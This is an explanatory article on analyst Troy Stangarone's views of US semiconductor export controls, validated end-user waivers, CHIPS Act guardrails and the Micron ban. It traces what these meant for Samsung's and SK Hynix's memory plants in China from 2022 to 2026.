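# Troy Stangarone on US chip export controls and their effect on Korean chipmakers

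## Who is Troy Stangarone, and why do US controls on China reach Korean factories?

Troy Stangarone is a Washington analyst who studies the Korean economy and the trade and technology policy that affects it. Since at least 2023 he has written about how the US effort to hold back China's chip industry also affects South Korean chipmakers. The two largest, Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, make a large share of their memory chips in China with American equipment. US export controls require a government licence to send listed goods, software or technology to particular countries or firms, or for particular uses. When the US tightened these controls against China in October 2022, they applied to Korean-owned plants there as well as Chinese ones. The two firms have needed special permission to keep their plants supplied ever since.

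Stangarone came to chips through trade policy. He studied political science and economics at the University of Memphis and international relations at the London School of Economics. He worked on foreign affairs and trade for Senator Robert Torricelli, and was later senior director at the Korea Economic Institute of America (KEI), a Washington think tank. He then moved to the Wilson Center, another Washington institute, where he directed the centre for Korean history and public policy and was deputy director of the Indo-Pacific programme, according to the center's biographical page, *Troy Stangarone*. He has since left the Wilson Center and is back at KEI as a visiting senior fellow, according to KEI's biography, *Troy Stangarone*, current in September 2026. He is also a non-resident fellow at the Carnegie Mellon Institute for Strategy and Technology, a columnist for The Korea Times and a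 contributor to The Diplomat, a magazine on Asian affairs.

Stangarone was writing about how American technology policy affects South Korea before the 2022 controls. In a column for The Diplomat, he argued that the US ban on Huawei, the Chinese telecoms firm, could help its Korean competitors but would also bring long-term costs. His earliest known work on the 2022 controls is *The Role of South Korea in the U.S. Semiconductor Supply Chain Strategy*, an April 2023 brief addressed to Congress. No statements by him have turned up from October 2022, when the rules came out, or October 2023, when Washington revised the Korean exemption, though he may have commented at the time.

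### Memory chips and the plants in China

DRAM is fast working memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. NAND is flash memory, used for storage, that keeps its contents without power. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is stacked DRAM placed beside an AI processor to feed it data quickly. HBM mattered little in the first two years of the controls. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, notes in *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* that neither the 2022 nor the 2023 rules restricted HBM sales to China as a whole, and that this changed only in December 2024. The Korean firms' early trouble was mainly over the machines going into their plants rather than the chips they made there.

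Stangarone wrote in his 2023 brief that Samsung and SK Hynix together held nearly 70% of the world market for DRAM and about 50% for NAND. Chips of all kinds were South Korea's largest export in 2022, at almost 19% of the total. The two firms have three memory plants in China: Samsung's in Xi'an makes NAND, SK Hynix's in Wuxi makes DRAM, and SK Hynix's in Dalian, bought from Intel, makes NAND. Stangarone estimated the plants' share of each firm's output in the brief and again in a September 2025 article for The Diplomat, *US Policy Shift Complicates South Korean Semiconductor Operations in China*.

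| Share of the firm's output made in China | April 2023 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung, NAND | 40% | 35–40% |
| SK Hynix, DRAM | half | 40% |
| SK Hynix, NAND | upward of 30% | 20% |

Other estimates make it doubtful that the table shows a retreat from China. John Liu's CNN article *How the US exerts controls over foreign chipmakers in China*, also from September 2025, cited estimates from the research firm Bernstein that Samsung made 30% of its NAND in China, and SK Hynix 35% of its DRAM and around 37% of its NAND. The last figure is nearly double Stangarone's for the same month. Such estimates may count wafers, finished chips or storage capacity, and neither Stangarone nor Liu says which. In both sets, roughly a fifth to two fifths of each product came from China in 2025. Bernstein also estimated that the Korean plants there supplied 15% of the world's NAND and 10% of its DRAM.

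### The rules of 7 October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and administers export controls, issued the new rules on 7 October 2022. Its stated purpose was to limit China's ability to buy or make advanced chips for military uses, including supercomputers and artificial intelligence. The rules did not target Korean firms, but they applied to those firms' fabs (chip factories) in China because BIS defined the restricted plants by location and product, regardless of owner.

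In *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security set the threshold for DRAM at a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less. Half-pitch is half the distance between repeating features on the chip. The threshold for NAND was 128 or more layers of memory cells. These specifications are ordinary for a large memory maker. According to Stangarone, Samsung was still moving its Xi'an plant beyond 128-layer NAND in 2025, so the plant had been working exactly at the threshold.

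Once a fab in China crossed a threshold, its suppliers needed a licence. According to *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the requirement applied to any item under US export jurisdiction, even a bolt, if the exporter knew it would be used to develop or produce chips at such a plant. BIS also ruled out all licence exceptions for this end use, so suppliers could not use the usual one for replacement parts.

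Ownership mattered only when officials judged the licence application. A Chinese-owned fab faced a presumption of denial. For a fab belonging to a multinational from the United States or a partner country, officials would decide case by case, looking at the level of technology, the customers and the firm's plans for complying with the rules. That put Samsung and SK Hynix in a much better position than their Chinese rivals, but still a weak one. Liu points out that chipmaking needs constant adjustment, maintenance and replacement of parts, and a licence that officials would probably grant would be of limited help when a machine stopped. BIS forecast only 25 additional licence applications a year from this restriction and a companion one on Chinese toolmaking. That number looks low for plants that take deliveries all the time, unless each licence was to cover many shipments.

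A further clause required "US persons", a legal category that includes American citizens and companies, to have a licence from 12 October to support the production in China of chips above the thresholds. Support included shipping, arranging shipments and servicing, even for equipment otherwise outside US jurisdiction, so an American engineer could need a licence to repair a foreign-made machine in Wuxi. For a fab owner, this clause was perhaps the more alarming of the two, because stockpiled tools are of little use if nobody may maintain them.

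KLA, an American maker of equipment that inspects chips for defects, responded quickly to the two restrictions. Roh and Bae (2022), in *KLA to stop chip tool supply to customers in China*, relayed a Reuters report of an email from KLA's legal department to its staff in China. According to the email, KLA would end sales and service to advanced fabs there at 11:59 p.m. on 11 October, a minute before the clause on US persons took effect. The email repeated the BIS thresholds for NAND and DRAM. In the Malay Mail's (2022) version of the report, the same Reuters source said that the halt also covered SK Hynix's and Intel's plants in China, and that managers had told staff to relax for a couple of months. SK Hynix said it would apply for a licence.

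KLA did not wait to find out whether SK Hynix would get one. Its lawyers concluded that the rule covered the Korean plants, and the company stopped supplying them. An SK Hynix official told Asia Times the next day that KLA had probably been "conservative". That may be right, but a supplier that risks breaking US law has good reason to be cautious. KLA was also hard to replace. Scott Foster, an analyst at LightStream Research in Tokyo, told the same outlet that the company had a dominant share of the inspection equipment market, though not a monopoly.

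### From the one-year waiver to validated end-user status

Within a day, on 12 October, SK Hynix disclosed that after talks the Commerce Department had authorised it to supply its Chinese facilities with the equipment and other items needed to develop and produce DRAM, without the additional licences that the new rules required. The authorisation ran for one year. Asia Times reported that Samsung had declined to comment, while the Yonhap news agency cited unnamed sources who said that Samsung had received the same terms. Stangarone later said the reversal was quick because the Biden administration had never meant to hobble the Korean plants. The original rule's provision for case-by-case review supports him, because it shows that BIS had at least foreseen that foreign-owned fabs would need different treatment.

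The waiver left one prohibition in place, which barred both firms from bringing in extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. The Dutch company ASML makes these machines, which print the finest patterns on a chip. Foster thought this was the more serious problem in the long run. He said SK Hynix could buy enough of KLA's tools during the one-year waiver to last for years, but a DRAM plant without EUV might fall behind plants elsewhere once the industry adopted it.

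The waivers also lasted only a year. In April 2023 Stangarone described Korean concern about whether Samsung and SK Hynix could keep running their Chinese facilities after that. The concern lasted into late September, only weeks before the deadline. Alan Estevez, the under secretary who headed BIS, had said in June that the department intended to extend the waivers, but it had still not officially announced an extension.

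South Korea's presidential office and the two companies said on 9 October 2023 that the firms could supply US chip equipment to their Chinese factories indefinitely without separate US approvals, according to the Inquirer's *S. Korean firms get indefinite waiver on US chip gear supplies* (2023). The permission took the form of validated end-user (VEU) status, a standing authorisation to send listed items to a named plant without a licence for each shipment.

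The Commerce Department created the VEU programme in 2007. The Federal Register's *Existing Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2023) amended the firms' existing entries, and it cites notices going back to 2010 for SK Hynix and 2013 for Samsung. Stangarone was therefore not quite right when he wrote in 2025 that the firms "initially received" VEU status under the Biden administration, after the controls.

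Samsung and SK Hynix's older status did not protect them in October 2022 because validated end-users could not use what they received for any activity restricted by part 744 of the export regulations. BIS had put both the new rule on fabs and the new rule on US persons in that part. The 2023 amendment exempted the two companies from those provisions. It also widened the list of goods they could receive to everything under US export jurisdiction, apart from EUV equipment and the parts, software and technology that go with it. Samsung's entry covered NAND production at Xi'an and SK Hynix's covered DRAM production at Wuxi, but neither included the Dalian plant.

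Both the waiver and VEU status let suppliers ship spare parts without a separate licence. But the waiver expired after a year, whereas the VEU authorisation had no end date, which matters to a firm deciding whether to re-equip a fab. In return for VEU status, the firms accepted continuing supervision. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Issues Rule to Strengthen National Security Partnership* (2023) lists the programme's conditions, which include civilian use only, advance US approval of customers, measures to protect technology, and regular reporting and review.

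The indefinite authorization could still be revoked. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments decides who is on the VEU list and can add or remove companies. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) records that in September 2025 BIS removed the Korean plants from the list, effective 31 December.

### The CHIPS Act guardrails

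The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 created another American limit on Samsung's and SK Hynix's Chinese plants, separate from the export controls. The act offers subsidies to companies that make chips in the United States. Around that time, Samsung announced a $17 billion fab there, and SK Hynix announced a $15 billion packaging plant and research facility. Subsidy recipients must accept conditions, known as guardrails, that restrict the expansion of their operations in China for ten years.

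The Commerce Department softened these conditions before they became final. Its March 2023 proposal would have limited investments to expand chipmaking in China to $100,000, in an industry where single plants cost billions, and would have measured a plant's capacity by the month. Tom Ramage, in *Korea's CHIPS Concerns are Mildly Assuaged*, an article for KEI, explains that the final rule of 22 September 2023 dropped the dollar limit and counted wafers over a year, so that one unusual month would not distort the result. Ramage thought the first version would have forced the Korean firms to choose between the United States and China. But Stangarone, in his April brief, judged that the proposed guardrails had already lessened concern about the Korean firms' plants in China. He gave more space to other conditions on the subsidies, such as profit sharing and the demand for information about a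 firm's management, technology and expected profits.

The guardrails limit how much a company may produce in China if it has accepted a subsidy. Export controls restrict what suppliers may send to its plants there, whether or not it took the subsidy. Permission under one does not satisfy the other. A fab with full VEU status could import a new production line without a licence and still breach the terms of its owner's subsidy by running it. A firm that turned down the subsidy would avoid the guardrails but still need permission for its tools. Stangarone relied on this distinction when he assessed the loss of VEU status in 2025. He reasoned that because the guardrails already held back expansion for a decade, the loss would do more harm to the firms' ability to upgrade their existing plants.

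## What does Stangarone think allies owe each other when controls cause losses?

In May 2023, while Samsung and SK Hynix were still relying on their one-year waiver, China retaliated against Micron, their main American rival in memory chips. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's chips, saying the company's products posed serious security risks. The US government rejected that finding and called the ban economic coercion, meaning trade or regulatory pressure intended to make another state or firm change its policy. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron together held more than 90% of the world market for DRAM and more than 60% for NAND, so a Chinese customer that dropped Micron would probably turn to one of the Korean firms.

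The US government had already asked Seoul in April to urge its chipmakers not to fill the gap if China banned Micron, according to a Financial Times report that The Korea Times relayed in *US urges Korea not to fill chip shortfalls in China* (2023). Selling to customers a banned competitor can no longer supply is called backfilling. The news came out the day before President Yoon Suk Yeol began a state visit to the United States, and KED Global, in *S.Korea wary of tougher US anti-China moves for chipmakers*, called the request the first known of its kind. After the ban, Seoul said it would not encourage its firms to take Micron's place, but it did not discourage them either and called backfilling a commercial decision.

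### The "worst of both worlds"

In June 2023 Stangarone argued, in The Diplomat's *China's Ban of Micron*, that South Korea would lose whether or not its firms made up for Micron's lost sales in China. China might retaliate against South Korea if they refused, but filling the gap might damage South Korea's relations with the United States. Memory chips made up 9% of South Korea's exports in 2022, and a little over 70% of those chip exports went to China and Hong Kong.

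His evidence for the Chinese threat was the dispute over THAAD, an American missile defence system deployed in South Korea. China punished Lotte, the Korean conglomerate that had owned the site. Inspectors alleged fire safety violations at its Chinese supermarkets, and at least 87 of the 99 stores had to close. Lotte lost an estimated $1.7 billion before it left the country. China also stopped group tours to South Korea, at an estimated cost of $24 billion, and restricted Korean entertainment. The two governments agreed to normalise economic relations in 2017, yet China allowed no new Korean online game or film until December 2021. Stangarone concluded that Chinese retaliation continues after Beijing agrees to end it. He also noted that the first Trump administration did nothing to help.

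The THAAD case shows that Beijing will hurt Korean businesses that have no part in a dispute. Stangarone thought the chipmakers were fairly safe because China needed their memory, and he expected any retaliation to hit their sister companies or other industries. But THAAD is a loose parallel, because hosting a missile system was a public act of the South Korean government. It is much harder to accuse a company of selling a little less than it could, especially in a year when the whole industry had spare capacity. The American request had leaked, though, so Beijing knew what to look for.

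The sales at issue were small compared with these possible reprisals. Growth rates in Stock Analysis' *Micron Technology, Inc. (MU)* imply that Micron earned about $2.2 billion in mainland China in the fiscal year of the ban, and operators of critical infrastructure accounted for only part of that. The estimated loss from tourism alone after THAAD was about eleven times the $2.2 billion. The firms also needed Washington's permission to keep their Chinese plants supplied. Seoul therefore had more reason to worry about offending either government than about winning or losing Micron's customers.

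### A fair request, but not a threat

The same month, Stangarone's Korea Times column *Economic coercion* asked whether it is appropriate for a government to tell its firms to pass up business when China targets a company from an allied country. He thought the request "seems appropriate" in Micron's case, given the national security implications, but only if Washington would do the same for Korea. If China ever banned Samsung or SK Hynix, Washington would have to be willing to explain to Micron why it should not take over their lost sales, even though both governments regarded the final choice as commercial.

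He also thought allied governments might accept losses in a dispute with clear ties to national security, but would be less willing to do so the less serious the issue was. A promise not to backfill would not always help either. In the THAAD dispute, China targeted Korean culture and tourism, for which the United States had no substitutes to withhold from Chinese customers. Stangarone suggested public condemnation and complaints to the World Trade Organization for such cases, citing a CSIS study of Australia's experience during the pandemic.

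The article in The Diplomat is less favourable to Washington. Stangarone noted that the United States had leverage over the Korean firms because they needed it to extend their waiver. He wrote that using that leverage would amount to economic coercion of an ally to counter economic coercion by China. He also doubted that refusing to backfill was wise in the long run, since a Chinese maker such as YMTC might take the business.

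The two articles are compatible on most points, since a government can ask for something without threatening anyone, and a proper request can still be a bad idea. But in June 2023 a request was hard to distinguish from a threat. The US government would decide within months whether to extend the waiver that let the Korean plants receive American tools, and Korean executives almost certainly had that decision in mind when they considered its request. The Korea Times column, which finds the request appropriate, does not mention the waiver.

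The appeal to national security also needs more explanation than Stangarone gives it. American rules did not generally stop Samsung and SK Hynix from selling ordinary memory to China, so replacing Micron's chips would have given Chinese buyers little that they could not already get. Deterrence is a better argument, because if China can punish an American company without suffering any shortage, it has more reason to do the same after the next round of controls. But deterrence would have worked only if all the alternative suppliers declined to replace Micron's chips, including Kioxia and Western Digital, which The Diplomat article also names.

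Stangarone ended that article by asking how much loss states would accept for their allies and what compensation those allies would offer in return. He proposed no amount or mechanism. His condition of reciprocity comes closest to an answer, and it would cost the United States nothing unless China banned a Korean chipmaker.

### The case for holding back

Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, saw much less of a dilemma. He told a CSIS event on 1 June 2023 that Korean firms that profited from China's attempt to punish the United States would "destroy the trust" between the allies, according to The Asia Business Daily's *US Expert*. He wanted allies to agree not to fill the gap left by Micron. Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House committee on competition with China, publicly urged Seoul to stop its firms from filling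 it.

Atkinson also appealed to Korean self-interest. He believed that China meant to drive one of the three big memory makers out of business, and that it could as easily be SK Hynix as Micron. He thought Samsung would survive but could lose market share. On this view, a Korean firm that helps China do without Micron weakens a defence it may need itself.

Stangarone and Atkinson both worried about Chinese competitors but drew opposite conclusions. The kind of agreement Atkinson wanted could bind Korean, Japanese and American companies, but not YMTC or CXMT, China's leading makers of NAND and DRAM. Those two had limited capacity in 2023, and YMTC did not expect its new fab to open until the second half of 2024, so a joint refusal might have caused China real difficulty for a year or two. The longer the refusal lasted, the more it would have helped the Chinese firms find customers. Atkinson's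 plan therefore looks strongest as a short-term measure, and Stangarone's doubt applies mainly to continuing it for longer.

### What became of Micron's business in China

The ban did lasting damage to one part of Micron's Chinese business. In October 2025, Jin and Goh reported in *Micron to exit server chips business in China after ban, sources say* that the company would stop supplying server chips to data centres in China because those sales had never recovered. It would keep two Chinese customers with large data centres abroad, including the computer maker Lenovo, and keep selling to Chinese car and phone makers. Micron's *Statement on Data Center Business in China* (2025) confirmed that the 2023 ban had affected the business but still called China an important market. Earlier in October, Micron's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2025) told investors that the ban had cut its revenue from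 companies based in mainland China and Hong Kong and had made it harder to compete "in China and elsewhere".

The trend in sales to mainland China as a whole was less clear. The table combines data from Stock Analysis with figures from Micron's 2026 annual report, as reported in Duprey's *Micron Has $14.6 Billion in China-Linked Revenue* (2026). Micron's fiscal year ends around the end of August, and the 2023 figures are calculated from the 2024 growth rates.

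| Fiscal year | Revenue from mainland China | Share of Micron's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about $2.2 billion | 14% |
| 2024 | $3.05 billion | 12% |
| 2025 | $2.64 billion | 7% |
| 2026 | $8.34 billion | 6% |

Jin and Goh gave a higher figure, $3.4 billion or 12% of revenue, for Micron's last business year, though 12% fits fiscal 2024 better than 2025. Micron's Chinese revenue rose by about 40% in the first full year after the ban and more than tripled in 2026. Much of the 2026 increase probably reflects higher prices, since Duprey reports that Micron's gross margin almost doubled over the year, to 87%. Micron's revenue elsewhere grew much faster, so China's share fell by more than half.

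In 2023 Stangarone thought the ban itself was less dangerous to Micron than the signal it might send to Chinese makers of phones and other consumer goods, who bought most of the chips Micron sold in China. Micron's continuing sales to phone and car makers suggest that no general boycott followed. Its serious loss was in chips for servers, just as AI was increasing demand for them. According to Jin and Goh, investment in Chinese computing data centres rose ninefold in 2024, and Micron missed that boom.

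According to the same report, Samsung, SK Hynix, YMTC and CXMT all benefited from Micron's absence. Howard Liu (2026) wrote in *Micron posts record revenue on AI surge* that the two Chinese firms were gaining market share in both DRAM and NAND by June 2026. Neither account divides Micron's lost sales among the four, so we can't tell from them how much more the Chinese firms would have won if the Korean ones had stayed out. They do indicate that the Korean firms profited, as Atkinson had feared. Even so, Samsung and SK Hynix received their indefinite authorisation only five months after the ban. Either Washington chose not to use its leverage, or the firms had given it private assurances.

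### What he asked of Congress

Stangarone had made more concrete proposals in his April 2023 brief to Congress. The brief came out before China's ban, so it deals with the costs that American policy itself imposed on South Korea. He wanted Congress to hold hearings on US semiconductor strategy. Members would examine whether the export controls were flexible enough to protect national security without undermining the businesses of America's partners. They would also look at the CHIPS Act subsidies, whose conditions he thought might discourage the investment the act was meant to attract.

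He also asked Congress to pass the Partner with Korea Act, which would provide visas for skilled Korean professionals. He said the visas were part of the bargain over the US-Korea free trade agreement and that Congress had never delivered them. Samsung and SK Hynix were planning American plants, and the industry feared a shortage of qualified workers. Experienced Koreans could fill jobs while Americans trained for them.

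Finally, Stangarone argued that investment should flow in both directions. Korean companies were putting billions into the United States, but American investment in South Korea's chip industry had received less attention. He gave the example of DuPont, an American company that invested in making photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical used in chipmaking, after Japan restricted exports to South Korea. DuPont was, in effect, helping a US ally replace a supply that Japan had put at risk.

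These measures would not compensate Korean firms for sales lost in China. The visas and investment would make it easier for them to earn money elsewhere, and the hearings might have led to less costly controls. The measures are modest, but Congress could have acted on them without first agreeing with Seoul on who had lost what.

### The 2024 request for matching controls

A year later the United States asked South Korea for much more. Hawkins and Kim (2024) reported in *U.S. pushes South Korea to follow its lead and tighten export controls* that American officials wanted South Korea to restrict exports to China of equipment and technology for making advanced chips. The restrictions would follow the American rules of October 2022 and cover logic chips more advanced than 14 nanometres, as well as DRAM. The two governments held detailed talks in March 2024, and American officials hoped for an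 agreement before the G7 summit in June.

Backfilling was again part of the problem, this time with tools and parts rather than memory. South Korea was the second-largest exporter of chipmaking materials and parts to China, after Japan, and had its own toolmakers, such as Hanmi Semiconductor and Jusung Engineering. Korean officials hesitated partly because they feared penalties from Beijing while Samsung and SK Hynix still had plants in China. The trade minister, Cheong Inkyo, said that South Korea was reviewing its controls through a multinational framework and would need months to introduce any. China's foreign ministry publicly urged Seoul to make "independent decisions".

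South Korea appears not to have adopted the controls Washington wanted. CSIS's 2025 study *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* found that no ally had controls on advanced chips covering all of China, with the partial exception of Taiwan. Nor had any ally publicly restricted sales to Chinese chip and AI firms the way the United States had. Gregory Allen and Isaac Goldston, who wrote the study, did not think the law was the main obstacle, because South Korea could have introduced at least some of these controls under its existing powers.

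In December 2024, without Seoul's agreement, the United States widened its foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to goods made abroad with American technology. The rule now covered Korean chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory even when a company shipped them from South Korea. CSIS notes that South Korea might later win an exemption by adopting equivalent controls. That gave Seoul a reason to cooperate, but it also meant that the United States was pressuring an ally's exporters in order to change the ally's policy. Stangarone had objected to similar pressure eighteen months earlier, when he wrote about Micron and opposed using the waiver as leverage.

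ITIF's *South Korea Should Choose Friends Over Foes for Semiconductor Production* (2025) argued that South Korea should, for its own good, align its export controls with US standards and ban the transfer of technology with military uses. It would still sell chips to China but depend on it less. China bought 32.8% of South Korea's chip exports in 2024, and ITIF expected these sales to shrink anyway as Chinese suppliers improved. In return, Seoul should seek a "chips-for-trade" arrangement with Washington that would keep exports uninterrupted and limit blanket tariffs. This partly answers Stangarone's question about compensation, but South Korea would give up business immediately in exchange for promises that a later administration could break.

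Wonho Yeon, who headed the economic security team at the Korea Institute for International Economic Policy, took a position between the two. The title of his essay in *The Post-October 7 World*, by Allen, Yeon and colleagues, calls for "increased (but quiet)" coordination with Washington on export controls. Seoul's fear of Chinese penalties is an obvious reason to keep it quiet. Like Stangarone, Yeon was interested in reciprocity. Yeon (2023) noted that President Yoon had stressed the word in his address to Congress that April, and took this as a sign of hard bargaining over American subsidies and tax credits.

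In February 2025 Stangarone still favoured coordination but put more emphasis on its costs. He was speaking at a webinar about restrictions on investment in China, which Brookings published as *US, South Korean, and Japanese Approaches to Economic Security* (2025). He said that such policies needed coordination to work, recalling that after the Second World War the United States cut off technology to the Soviet Union but European allies sold it. But he wanted the restrictions to be selective, distinguishing between a purely financial investment, a wholly owned factory and a deal that would give technology to a Chinese firm.

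He also pointed out that the controls would hurt the United States as well as South Korea. The Korean plants in China served American customers as well as Chinese ones, and he was "fairly certain" that many of the Korean memory chips in iPhones came from them. If restrictions cut the Korean firms' profits, they would have less to spend on research, and Chinese competitors could overtake them more easily. This is a stronger argument in Washington than an appeal to fairness, because it gives the United States its own reason to limit its allies' losses.

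Stangarone did not expect the second Trump administration to be receptive. He thought it would cooperate with South Korea and Japan on security, but that a united economic front would be difficult because the administration believed allies had treated the United States unfairly. Less than seven months after the Brookings discussion, Washington announced that it would withdraw the Korean plants' standing permission.

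## What did Samsung and SK Hynix lose when their standing permission ended?

On 29 August 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would take Korean chipmakers' plants in China off its validated end-user (VEU) list. *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) removed the entries for Samsung, SK Hynix and Intel Semiconductor (Dalian), the old name of SK Hynix's plant in Dalian. The rule was published in the Federal Register on 2 September and took effect 120 days later, on 31 December, so suppliers could keep shipping under the old terms until then.

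After that they would need licences again. BIS expected about 1,000 extra applications a year, compared with the 25 it had forecast for the 2022 restrictions. It estimated that they would take 495 hours a year in total, or about half an hour each. That covers filling in the form but leaves out the wait for BIS to reply, which would matter more to a fab with a broken machine. Sanjeev Rana, head of Korea research at the brokerage CLSA, told Liu that applying at every step would be "cumbersome", and that delays could disrupt production and push up memory prices.

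In the press release *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025), BIS also said it intended to grant licenses for what the firms needed to operate their existing fabs in China, but not for expanding capacity or upgrading technology there.

### The case for ending VEU status

BIS described VEU status as a "Biden-era loophole" and a privilege that no US-owned fab in China had. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads the bureau, said such loopholes put American companies at a competitive disadvantage.

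Stangarone disputed this in his September 2025 article for The Diplomat. He wrote that no American chip company still had a fab in China. SK Hynix had completed its purchase of Intel's facilities there earlier that year. The Trump administration would probably oppose any attempt by an American company to build a new one. BIS may have been thinking of the Korean firms' rival Micron, but it did not say so. "Loophole" is also an odd word for a permission that BIS deliberately widened for these two firms in 2023.

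Chris McGuire, a former White House and State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, gave Congress a fuller argument for strict equipment controls that November. In *Protecting the Foundation*, McGuire (2025) pointed out that chipmaking tools make up 70–80% of the capital cost of an advanced fab, and that five American, Dutch and Japanese companies hold 80–85% of the world market for them. He thought a Chinese fab using only Chinese tools could probably make nothing better than 90-nanometre chips, a technology from 2004. Without access to foreign tools, China cannot make the advanced chips that Washington also refuses to sell it.

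McGuire believed the controls had slowed China but were too easy to evade, because many applied only to particular companies. Chinese chipmakers set up affiliates faster than American officials could list them, and some unlisted Huawei fabs stood across the street from listed ones. He wanted the US government to ban the sale to anyone in China of tools that can process 300-millimetre wafers, the size that all advanced fabs use. Under his proposal, allies that did not adopt matching controls would lose their exemption from the American rules on foreign-made tools.

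McGuire did not discuss VEU status or the Korean plants, though a ban covering all of China would reach them unless Congress or BIS made an exception. His evidence concerns Chinese companies that obtained tools through subsidiaries and front companies. It would count against the Korean plants only if equipment or know-how leaked from them to Chinese firms, and neither he nor BIS gave an example of such a leak. A rule without exceptions is easier to enforce, which is a reason to end VEU status even if nothing leaked, but the simpler rule would burden allied companies.

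### Planned upgrades

In the same article, Stangarone wrote that the plants' upgrades might stall, that Washington might charge for licences, that it might use them to extract investment in the United States, and that the firms would move some production back to South Korea. No 2026 comments by him on these questions have turned up.

Stangarone considered the threat to upgrades the most serious. Samsung was moving its Xi'an plant from 128-layer to 286-layer NAND, which stores more data in the same area, and SK Hynix planned to modernise its DRAM plant in Wuxi. He thought it was unclear whether the firms could finish these projects, but he did not predict that Washington would stop either one.

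Washington approved supplies for 2026 before VEU status expired. The trade publication eeNews Europe reported that officials would reassess the approvals every year, and that the two companies declined to comment. Nam (2026) reports in *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion* that the licences allow limited quantities of certain American equipment but exclude equipment for upgrades or expansion. The table compares the licences with the earlier VEU terms for Xi'an and Wuxi.

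| | VEU status from October 2023 | Licences for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | No end date | One year |
| American goods allowed | Everything except EUV equipment and related items | Certain equipment and technology, in limited quantities |
| Upgrades | Allowed, except with EUV | Not allowed |
| Expansion | Allowed, within the CHIPS Act guardrails | Not allowed |

An annual licence is much less disruptive than a separate application for every shipment. But a fab owner must presumably estimate its needs a year ahead, and cannot count on getting American parts for a machine after December. Negotiations over the 2027 permits were still going on in early November 2026, and no approval had become public by the first week of December.

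It isn't clear what happened to the two upgrades. The firms had four months' notice, during which they could still bring in tools under the old terms, so Samsung may have received much of what it needed for 286-layer production. Nam (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang's potential exit casts shadow over Korea's AI road map* that in November 2026 both companies were still seeking to invest in modernising their Chinese plants, which suggests they had work left to do. Stangarone's concern is reasonable given the terms of the licences.

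Samsung and SK Hynix may have looked for a way around the restriction. TrendForce's *U.S. Export Curbs Backfire?* (2026) cites a Reuters report that both were evaluating etching machines from AMEC, a Chinese toolmaker, as a backup for maintaining and upgrading their existing lines in China. Samsung denied having tested or considered AMEC's tools for its Chinese plants, and SK Hynix declined to comment. If the report is right, the licensing policy could bring a Chinese toolmaker two demanding new customers. McGuire had proposed a rule to prevent this by barring any fab, anywhere, from using both American and Chinese equipment. That rule would deny Samsung and SK Hynix the backup without easing the original restriction.

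### A charge for licences

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD had agreed to pay the US government 15% of their revenue from certain AI chips sold in China in return for export licences. Stangarone wrote that Samsung and SK Hynix could not rule out a similar demand.

The government raised its fee for AI chips. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell more powerful models to China for a 25% fee, and BIS issued a rule to implement the policy in January 2026, according to the law firm Pillsbury. But no fee has been reported for the Korean plants' licences. Nvidia was asking to sell a product at a large profit, whereas the Korean firms needed parts to keep factories running. A fee on their licences would have fallen either on the American toolmakers or on the output of an ally's plants. Stangarone had raised the fee only as a possibility, so its absence does not refute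 him, but this was the least successful of his four expectations.

### Dalian and the New York project

Stangarone also thought Washington could use the licences as leverage for more investment in American production. Rana believed the United States ultimately wanted the Korean firms to build memory fabs there. In 2026 the licences were linked to a very large American investment, though apparently SK Hynix made the connection.

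SK Hynix owns Solidigm, a California maker of storage drives formed from the NAND business that SK Hynix bought from Intel. Solidigm planned to spend about $45 billion on two NAND plants in Marcy, New York, and might eventually have spent $100 billion. SK Hynix also wanted to install American equipment in its second plant at Dalian. Unnamed sources told Reuters that SK Hynix needed to make more NAND, and more advanced NAND, at Dalian to help pay for the American plants, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026).

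One source said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Kessler seemed excited about the project when they met Solidigm's executives in late August. Over the next two months, the company met Commerce officials nearly ten times and redrafted its licence applications with their help. Yet in late October Kessler was still unwilling to allow more American tools into China to upgrade or expand production, though his department had not formally refused the licence. SK Hynix would also have needed the Treasury to waive restrictions on outbound investment, and the Treasury preferred to wait for Commerce.

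SK Hynix argued that it would only be filling an empty cleanroom, the dust-free hall where chips are made, not building a new facility. This is hard to reconcile with BIS's policy, because the new machines would increase chip output, and the firm reportedly wanted them for that purpose. Stangarone had thought that upgrades would suffer more than expansion, but the sources described the export licences and the Treasury waiver as the obstacles to expanding at Dalian.

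On 4 December 2026 the office of New York governor Kathy Hochul confirmed that Solidigm had dropped the New York project. Her spokesperson told Reuters it was unfortunate that the Trump administration "could not clear a path" for the investment, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026). A person familiar with the matter said the licences for the extra equipment at Dalian had still not been issued that day.

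Like the governor's office, Anthony Picente, the executive of the county where the plants would have stood, linked the two on the record. He said that Solidigm still needed licensing and that a federal tax credit would expire at the end of the year, according to China Money Network's *SK Hynix Drops $45 Billion New York Chip Factory Plans* (2026). Both offices had worked for the project, though, and had an interest in blaming Washington for its failure. Solidigm gave no reason. It said it was exploring possible sites around the world and had made no decision.

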